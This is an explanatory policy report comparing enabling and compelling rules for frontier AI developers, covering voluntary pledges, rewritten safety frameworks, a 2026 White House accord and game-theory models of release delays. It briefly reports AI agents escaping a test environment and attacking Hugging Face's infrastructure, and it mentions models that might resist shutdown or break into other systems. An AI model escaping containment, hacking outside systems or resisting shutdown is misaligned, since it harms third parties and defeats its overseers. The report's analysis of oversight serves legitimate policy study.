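# Enabling and compelling rules for frontier AI developers' safety practices

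## What is the difference between enabling and compelling a developer?

A government can enable safety work by removing obstacles for AI companies that are already willing to do it, for instance by promising that competition authorities will not prosecute rivals for warning each other about a dangerous fault. It can also compel the work by ordering companies to do it and punishing those that refuse. The choice between these approaches became a political issue in the United States in 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's computers and the heads of several AI companies called for their own industry to slow down.

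### Frontier developers and their safety practices

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few companies do this because it is so expensive. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten, with systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are among them.

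US state laws identify these companies by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetical operations. A company above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a large frontier developer and has the heaviest duties. The European Union's threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations. Computation is only a rough guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They would prefer a law that identifies companies by their total spending on research or computing.

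The safety practices in dispute are testing before release, outside evaluation, incident reporting, security, published frameworks and slowing down.

Testing before release means probing a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, before the public can use it. Much of this happens inside the company, but the government also takes part. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access to unreleased models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing and standards centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments. (The administration has since renamed it CAISSI, as part of replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.)

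An outside evaluator is a person or organisation, independent of the developer, that tests its models or examines its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a demanding form of outside evaluation in which a team from an independent organisation works inside the company with access much like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments and reports incidents. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

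Incident reporting covers failures that have already happened. State laws require reports of a "critical safety incident", which each law defines differently. Near misses, events that caused no serious harm but foreseeably could have, often fall outside such legal categories. Security mainly means protecting a model's weights, the numerical values that a thief could use to run a copy of it. A frontier AI framework is the developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. Slowing down means holding back gains in capability until safety work catches up, either alone or through a pacing agreement with competitors.

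Some of these practices burden a company much more than others. Publishing a plan takes only some staff time. But a company that reports an embarrassing failure may lose customers, and one that slows down may lose its lead over its rivals.

### Why law might be necessary

Developers do some of this work without being legally required to. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give several reasons why governments should not rely on voluntary efforts alone. Market incentives will probably push companies to spend too little on safety, especially if they believe the race is winner-takes-all. Some of the harm from an accident would also fall on people who have no connection with the developer, and it could exceed what the developer can pay. They also argue on democratic grounds that elected governments should have a say in how companies build and release a technology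 that is likely to transform society, even if every developer is scrupulous.

In July 2026, for example, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment in which the company was testing them, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Hugging Face, an outsider, bore a risk that OpenAI had created.

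None of this proves that orders work better than permission. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. A detailed order from a badly informed regulator can quickly go out of date. Developers also have a commercial reason to adopt safety practices that attract staff or customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then became much more interested in that practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own firm's influence, so it deserves some caution.

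### Enabling rules, conditional benefits and compelling rules

An enabling rule removes a legal risk or practical obstacle to something a developer is willing to do, and leaves the choice to the developer. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* describes one example, a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff. The bill would create a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that AI companies could share information about threats such as loss of control over their systems, but it wouldn't require them to share anything.

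A conditional benefit is a legal or financial reward for developers that choose to meet a safety condition. Liability shields and tax credits are the usual proposals, but government purchasing can work the same way. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), suggests that agencies should not buy products for sensitive government work if the products rely on frontier models that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. If this were the only rule, a developer could skip the evaluation and lose only those sales, though the choice would feel less free to a developer that depended on them.

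A compelling rule requires or forbids conduct and penalizes developers that break it, whatever they prefer. For example, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework and report critical safety incidents, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from those that do not (Morrison Foerster, *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025).

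Enabling rules leave the developer the most choice, conditional benefits leave less, and compelling rules leave the least. Compelling rules also vary widely in how much choice they leave. SB 53 requires developers to have a framework but lets them write it themselves. Schuett and colleagues contrast a broad principle, such as a duty to make systems "safe and secure", with a specific rule that prescribes the protocol for testing them. Both are binding, but the principle leaves the developer to work out the method.

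A mandatory rule can still leave the most important decision, whether to release a model, to the developer. OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could proceed without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical commentary on the blueprint, observes that such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with new models. A licensing system, in which a regulator must approve each model before public release, would be at the compelling end of the scale.

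### A test for each safety practice

Which kind of rule a practice needs depends on why the developer is not already doing it. Three questions sort this out:

1. Would the developer do it alone if the law removed the obstacles?
2. If not, would it do it if its rivals had to do it as well?
3. Or would it resist even then?

A developer that answers yes to the first question is willing to act alone, so an enabling rule should be enough, and the developer may not need even that. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators in September 2026 without waiting for a law or for its competitors, and by November it had begun working with them. But Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers, presumably because he doubted that all of them would follow. A practice that one company only needs to be allowed to adopt can therefore have to be required at another.

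Permission does little for a developer that would act only if its rivals had to, because the obstacle is competition. Slowing down is the clearest example. If a developer delays a model for six months of extra testing and its rivals do not, it loses customers to them. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, but no developer can arrange that alone.

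This middle case matters most for the choice between enabling and compelling, because here a mandatory rule gives developers something they want. Each company can no longer cut the practice, but it has assurance that its competitors cannot either. This helps explain why a developer might lobby for duties on itself. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress for annual independent audits, incident reporting and enforceable consequences for companies that fail to comply. An enabling rule could provide some of that assurance by letting competitors agree on a slower pace, which antitrust law may now forbid. But every important rival would have to sign the agreement and keep to it, and a single company that stayed out could profit from the others' restraint.

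A developer would resist other practices even if the law bound everyone. For OpenAI, giving the government power over release decisions looks like one of these. The company asked for an evaluation that would apply to all the most capable models, so its competitors would face the same burden, but it still specified that CAISI should have no power to approve or block releases. Only a compelling rule will secure such a practice, and the regulator should expect the company to look for the least it can do to comply.

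The test depends on knowing what developers want, which they have reasons to misstate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. A general slowdown could benefit the leading company. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Neither comment shows that Amodei was insincere, but a public statement of support is, by itself, weak evidence of what a developer wants. Stronger evidence is what the company does once the practice becomes burdensome, and whether it still supports a law after legislators have written the details.

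### Voluntary measures and enabling rules

A voluntary measure enables a developer only if it removes an obstacle, though people often use "voluntary" and "enabling" interchangeably. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord was voluntary, but as a bare pledge it removed no obstacle. A company that feared legal trouble from sharing safety findings with a rival still had that fear after signing.

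A pledge can still put pressure on those who sign it, though that pressure doesn't make the work itself any easier. Critics can hold a company to its public promise, and the Accord's vague reference to future "laws or regulations" maintains a regulatory threat, meaning the chance developers see of a binding rule if voluntary action falls short.

CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary too, and they come closer to enabling. The federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence that, as OpenAI's blueprint notes, no private company can replicate. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a weapon can't fully test this alone, so the government removes a practical obstacle by offering to run the tests.

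A duty on the company can also enable other people. SB 53, for example, strengthens whistleblower protections for employees who report AI safety violations, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. This rule compels the company by restricting what managers may do to an employee who speaks up, and it enables the employee by reducing the risk of speaking up while leaving the decision to them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for safe harbours for outside evaluators, which are legal promises that conduct meeting stated conditions will not lead to punishment or a lawsuit. They argue that both protections can bring out information that developers do not disclose themselves.

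The people in a company do not all want the same things. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Some of the staff evidently wanted more caution than their managers did. Asking whether "the developer" would adopt a practice voluntarily can hide that disagreement. A rule that protects the staff may change what the company does without prescribing a particular safety measure.

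### What "works better" means

People can disagree about whether a rule works because they are measuring different things. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) names two purposes for incident reporting, learning and accountability. Engineers might learn a great deal from confidential reports while nobody has to answer for the failures, so a confidential channel could succeed on one measure and fail on the other. Comparing enabling with compelling rules requires at least five measures.

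Participation, the share of developers that take part, is easy to count and to overrate. All the major US developers let CAISI test their models, which is an achievement, but participation doesn't measure what the tests found or whether any company changed a model as a result.

Candour is how fully and honestly developers disclose bad news. It is much harder to measure, because outsiders can't count the incidents a company keeps to itself. Checking the company's account usually requires an independent source, such as an evaluator, a whistleblower or a victim.

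Safety behaviour is what a developer does differently, such as delaying a release, repairing a fault or restricting what its agents can reach. Schuett and colleagues warn that very specific rules can encourage a box-ticking attitude. A company with that attitude may score well on participation while hardly changing its conduct.

Voluntary steps can take effect faster than laws. Amodei argues that because AI is advancing quickly, companies should set standards together while legislators work. Even after a law passes, it may be slow to take effect. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable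 of taking over the entire internet. If that is even roughly right, a rule whose terms are still unsettled after four years would come too late.

A practice survives commercial pressure if it lasts once it becomes expensive. It is too early to tell whether a new pledge will, because nobody has yet had to give up anything to keep it. The companies that signed the Accord were already under clear pressure. On the same day, OpenAI announced new products designed to act more independently, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors.

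A rule can improve one of these measures while worsening another. Heavy penalties for failing to report an incident may bring in more reports, but may also lead a company's lawyers to remove anything an engineer elsewhere could learn from.

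## What have developers done for safety when no law required it?

From 2023, frontier developers signed safety pledges, published frameworks and tested their models for dangerous abilities, even though US law gave them almost no duties specific to AI safety until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls these voluntary commitments the mechanism that actually governs the most capable AI systems.

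A developer with no legal duty may still face the threat of regulation or private pressure from officials. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that President Trump already controls the release of new frontier models through the equivalent of a licensing regime, without explicit authority from Congress. If so, some of the "voluntary" tests and delays of 2026 reflect the administration's wishes as well as the developers'.

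### Safety work that pays for itself

Developers have commercial reasons to do a good deal of safety work. Model weights are expensive to produce, and a thief would get them almost free, so developers have reason to secure them. Businesses want AI that follows instructions and behaves predictably, so research on controlling models also helps developers sell them. Blocking chatbot answers that would help someone make a bomb protects the company from scandal as well as protecting the public.

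Delay, frank disclosure and outside scrutiny are mostly burdens for the developer. Outside evaluators need staff time and access to secrets, and they may find a fault that the company then has to fix or explain.

Self-interest can also lead a company to carry out a safety practice only in part. A company whose model weights are stolen loses much of its investment, but if the thieves use the model to make a biological weapon, the harm to everyone else could be far greater. The company will tend to buy enough security to protect its business, which may be less than the public needs. In a post about its rewritten safety policy, Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report on the highest level of weight security, meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. RAND judged that level "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national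 security agencies.

Developers sometimes publicly delay a leading product for safety reasons. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because internal tests showed that it did not meet safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The announcement came about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and one day before AI executives met the president at the White House, when another scandal might easily have hurt OpenAI more than the delay did. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will wait when the public is watching, but weaker evidence of what it would do about a danger that only its own staff knew of.

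### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated images and audio.

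Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on these promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. Weight security, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could reach the weights. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

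The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored lowest (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original group's business practices already fitted the commitments more closely. If so, high scores may partly reflect what companies would have done without any pledge.

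Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. The average is inflated because many companies earned full marks by not making image or audio models. The eight companies that made such models still averaged 84%, and most of them followed an existing industry standard. All 16 companies described what their models could do, a disclosure similar to advertising.

Companies scored lowest on weight security, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the company scores it lists fit the lower figure.) The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor.

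Protecting weights is in a developer's own interest, so the low scores for weight security most likely reflect the fact that the researchers measured disclosure. A company may guard its weights well without saying so, partly because details could help a thief, and most of the commitments included no promise to publish anything. But secrecy can't fully explain the scores, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, and there is no sign that this weakened their security.

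The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% average could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of what companies did. It is a better measure of how much they disclosed. With no requirement to report on their promises, companies left the public unable to confirm nearly half of them.

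### What the published frameworks commit developers to

A frontier AI framework should be easier to judge than a pledge, because the company writes it about its own models. Twelve companies published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria were grouped under identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. They graded the written frameworks and did not check whether the companies followed them.

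Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are somewhat unfair to a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, because airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had already put in writing for each criterion.

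The gap between the typical company and this ceiling was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the ceiling 75%. In risk analysis the figures were 17% and 39%. Companies may have scored poorly in risk analysis largely because nobody yet knows how to calculate the chance that a model will escape control. Lack of knowledge hardly explains the low governance scores, since companies could borrow practices from banks or airlines. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive dedicated to risk. Appointing such people costs little money, but it limits managers' freedom, because an auditor or risk officer can challenge a decision to release a model.

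Anthropic scored 80% when Wang and colleagues gave credit for adequate public evidence of steps towards loosely worded promises, but 34% when Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments precise enough for an outsider to check. Developers in general did much better on the first measure. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final say.

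### How developers rewrote their frameworks

Anthropic made an unusually costly promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next "AI Safety Level", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Each level was a set of safeguards, and these became stricter as models became more capable.

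To meet the policy's third level, which is meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic developed automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It activated these safeguards in May 2025 and later judged their cost reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and Anthropic takes some credit for that.

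In the same month that it activated the third level, Anthropic stopped requiring security at that level to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users gaining access to a model without safeguards. The argument is plausible, but the timing shows how easily a company can change its own standard just as it takes effect.

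The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that the company cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time*, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

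Anthropic gave two further reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't confidently say that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Federal action on safety had also been slower than the company expected.

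Some critics replied that the original policy read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic could have made it conditional on rivals' actions from the start. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts the promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, defends it and considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had faced the dilemma it described and before the promise had forced it to stop anything, which seems to be the most important fact for the choice between rules.

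Anthropic kept a narrower version. It will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Both conditions are hard to meet, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether they hold. It says it might also pause in other cases, but does not commit to it.

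The new policy requires Anthropic to disclose more. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and in certain circumstances outside experts must review the reports with little or nothing redacted. Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. The July version also required it to say publicly when it had removed material. Overall, Anthropic gave up a promise to delay, which could have put it behind its competitors, and took on less burdensome promises of openness.

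Ten months earlier, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks in the world had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions have some value, particularly the public announcement, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

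The clause drew immediate criticism. Fortune (2025) reported it alongside complaints that OpenAI had made testing for election-style disinformation optional. The Decoder noted that the update followed reports that OpenAI's safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4. A detailed critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the document was not much of a commitment and pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to models with "critical" capabilities, the most dangerous category. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its forthcoming Astra system might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity and that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

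Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. In September 2025 it extended the framework to cover models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale and models that might resist human attempts to shut them down.

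All three companies now make part of their safety effort depend on their rivals. OpenAI's clause lets it lower an existing standard when a competitor is careless, whereas Anthropic promises to raise its standard when competitors are careful or far behind. If no company has a clear lead and at least one is always careless, the two arrangements could produce much the same behaviour.

Two of the companies also keep their legal compliance and their own policies in separate documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. The separation makes administrative sense because the laws define risks in their own terms. But it may leave the more ambitious promises in the document that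 a company can change most freely, and keep the legal document close to the minimum the law requires.

### The White House accord of September 2026

After the summer's AI attacks, the companies returned to Washington to make joint promises. Sundar Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

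The signatories agreed to four layers of checks on their frontier models. They would monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, paying particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into other systems. An internal team would confirm that the monitoring worked. An independent auditor or evaluator would also assess it. A committee of independent board members would receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixed any problems they found. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length, including a pledge to meet and agree on common safety standards.

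On paper, this list is better than it might seem. Stelling and colleagues had found that most frameworks lacked internal audit, among other things, so a company that carried out the accord seriously would probably have to change how it makes decisions. But the text does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could "define what counts as safety" and called the accord "deeply unimpressive", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Musk was less critical, comparing the arrangement to companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought was still better than each grading only its own.

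President Trump's phrase "morally binding" has no legal meaning. Under the accord, no agency can fine a signatory that never appoints an auditor, and no court can order it to appoint one. Public pressure works only when outsiders learn of a breach, and the accord doesn't promise to publish the auditors' findings. After studying the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones be precise, suited to the companies that sign them, and open to public verification. The accord suits its signatories reasonably well, since it concentrates on frontier models, but it does poorly on precision and public verification.

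The accord also leaves out a slowdown, the step that would have burdened the signatories most. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had proposed slowing frontier development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Yet the accord all six signed was about monitoring and auditing. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, noticed that it contained nothing about pacing, as Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* recounts. The White House may have been the obstacle, since Trump wanted rapid development.

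The administration soon sought more than the accord. On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology. Two weeks later its head, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the government had to turn the companies' commitments into action and that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting (MeriTalk, 2026).

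### What developers ask legislators for

On 10 June 2026, four months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, Amodei published an essay asking for a law that would bind both Anthropic and its rivals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that disclosure rules had been the right policy while the dangers were uncertain but were no longer enough. He proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft, with an independent body required to test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects.

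The government could then block a model, or reverse its release, if it found the risk unacceptable. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. He also asked for mandatory security standards and prompt incident reports, and said Anthropic would support the proposal with substantial money.

A government veto goes well beyond anything Anthropic had supported before. The company backed SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, but those laws mainly require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Anthropic was largely doing both already, so the laws added little to its own work while imposing new work on less careful competitors. A veto would apply to Anthropic's own models, and Amodei could not be sure they would pass. However, supporting such a power is easy while Congress is unlikely to create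 it. The real test of Anthropic's support will come if legislators draft a bill with a strict standard and a regulator the company dislikes.

OpenAI has come to favour weaker rules than it first requested. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. The company argued that such rules should be federal. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for a federal law omits the licensing power Altman had recommended, and the company has also supported a liability shield. Altman may have changed his mind for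 good reasons.

### Unwilling, or trapped by competition?

One explanation of this record is that frontier developers are profit-maximisers and that their charters and policies cannot change this. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars, which only large investors and cloud computing companies can supply, and they expect a return. On this view, they will not keep funding a developer whose principles might stop it from selling what they paid for. They can move their money and computing power to a competitor, and researchers will follow. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, and he was back in charge within days. A company that put safety ahead of profit would therefore fall behind, leaving only companies that put profit first at the frontier.

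On this view, a safety framework lasts only until it becomes inconvenient, because the people who wrote it can rewrite it. Policy work by developers is ordinary lobbying, even when sincere and talented people do it, because a company won't pay staff for long to promote laws that damage its business. If this view is right, developers may still do a great deal of voluntary safety work, since reliable products sell, but they will stop where it is no longer profitable. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause fits that prediction well.

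The other explanation is that some leaders want more caution but cannot act alone without falling behind competitors. Anthropic describes its own position this way. A company in this position would drop costly promises just as a profit-maximiser would, so the weakening of the frameworks does not show which explanation is right. Companies' requests to government are better evidence, because a developer held back by competition should want a strict rule as long as it covers everyone, whereas a profit-maximiser should want one that is cheap for itself and expensive for others.

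Amodei's request for a government veto supports the idea that competition traps developers, at least in Anthropic's case. The evidence is not conclusive, because a leading company with a large safety staff might pass the tests more easily than its rivals and so benefit from a veto. OpenAI's refusal to accept a veto is harder to explain by competition, though the company may simply not trust officials with that much power, a concern Amodei shares.

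Gaps in governance also seem to have causes inside the companies. Many had no internal auditor for safety or no clear statement of who could stop a release. Competition does little to explain this, since adding either would not have put a company far behind its rivals.

Under either explanation, legislators have to decide how far to trust developers' advice. A trapped company has a strong reason to help write a rule that would free it. But SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both build on frameworks the companies invented. If the sceptics are right, a legislature that starts from those frameworks is choosing among measures the industry already expected to tolerate.

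## When does theory say permission is enough, and when is force needed?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out which rule would change the decision of an unwilling or a trapped developer. Economists have also modelled why companies take voluntary steps to avoid new laws, and when they report their own violations. Most of these models concern pollution, but frontier developers face similar choices.

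### Two developers deciding whether to delay

Suppose two developers each have a new model that needs six more months of safety testing. Each can delay its release or rush it. The table uses invented values to show how much each outcome is worth to one developer, with its rival's value in brackets.

| | Rival delays | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | 6 (rival 6) | 2 (rival 8) |
| Developer rushes | 8 (rival 2) | 4 (rival 4) |

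If its rival delays, a developer gets 8 from rushing and 6 from delaying. If the rival rushes, those values fall to 4 and 2. Rushing is better by 2 either way, so both developers rush and get 4 each, although both would prefer to delay together and get 6 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Permission to talk does not change either company's incentives here. Even if the government exempted the two companies from antitrust law and their chief executives promised each other to delay, each would still gain 2 by rushing, whether or not it believed the other's promise.

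A penalty can solve the problem. If rushing carries an expected penalty above 2, each developer does better by delaying, whatever its rival does, and both end up with 6 instead of 4. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the values in the table are billions of dollars and the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $4 billion, far more than the penalties in current state laws.

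The penalty could also come from a contract. If the law let the two developers sign an agreement that courts would enforce, damages above 2 for breaking it would have the same effect as a fine, and both would want to sign. Allowing competitors to make enforceable agreements is therefore much more useful than only allowing them to talk.

Talking can be enough if a developer gains less by rushing alone. Suppose its payoff for doing so falls from 8 to 5, perhaps because customers distrust a company that skipped tests its competitor ran. A developer that expects its rival to delay now does better by delaying, which gives it 6 instead of 5. But if it expects its rival to rush, it still does better by rushing. Mutual delay and mutual rushing are both stable, because neither developer gains by changing course alone.

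The choice then depends on how confident a developer is that its rival will delay. If it thinks the rival will delay with probability x, delaying is worth 2 + 4x on average and rushing is worth 4 + x, so delaying is better only when x is above two-thirds. Developers can become that confident without the threat of a fine. A conversation might be enough, and an outside evaluator who could confirm that the rival was waiting would be more convincing.

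Verification can also help with the original payoffs if the developers face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every quarter, and each rushes permanently once it discovers that the other has rushed. A developer that cheats gains 2 in the first quarter and loses 2 in every later one. Cheating isn't worthwhile if, each quarter, the race has at least a 50% chance of continuing. If the rival needs two quarters to discover the cheating, the required chance rises to about 71%. Quick verification therefore helps deter cheating, but it does little in a race that one developer might soon win outright.

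These payoffs include only the developers' gains and losses, not the public's. If mutual rushing were worth 7 to each developer instead of 4, they would prefer it to mutual delay and have no reason to make an agreement, however dangerous their models were to everyone else. Permission to make one would not stop these unwilling developers from rushing. The expected penalty for rushing would have to exceed 5 to make delay the better choice whatever the rival did.

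### Optional promises with penalties for breaking them

One way to combine enabling and compelling rules is to let developers refuse to make a safety promise but punish those that make one and break it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea in a mathematical model of an AI race.

In their model, two developers advance in rounds towards a large prize. In each round a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves faster. A developer that skips them may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

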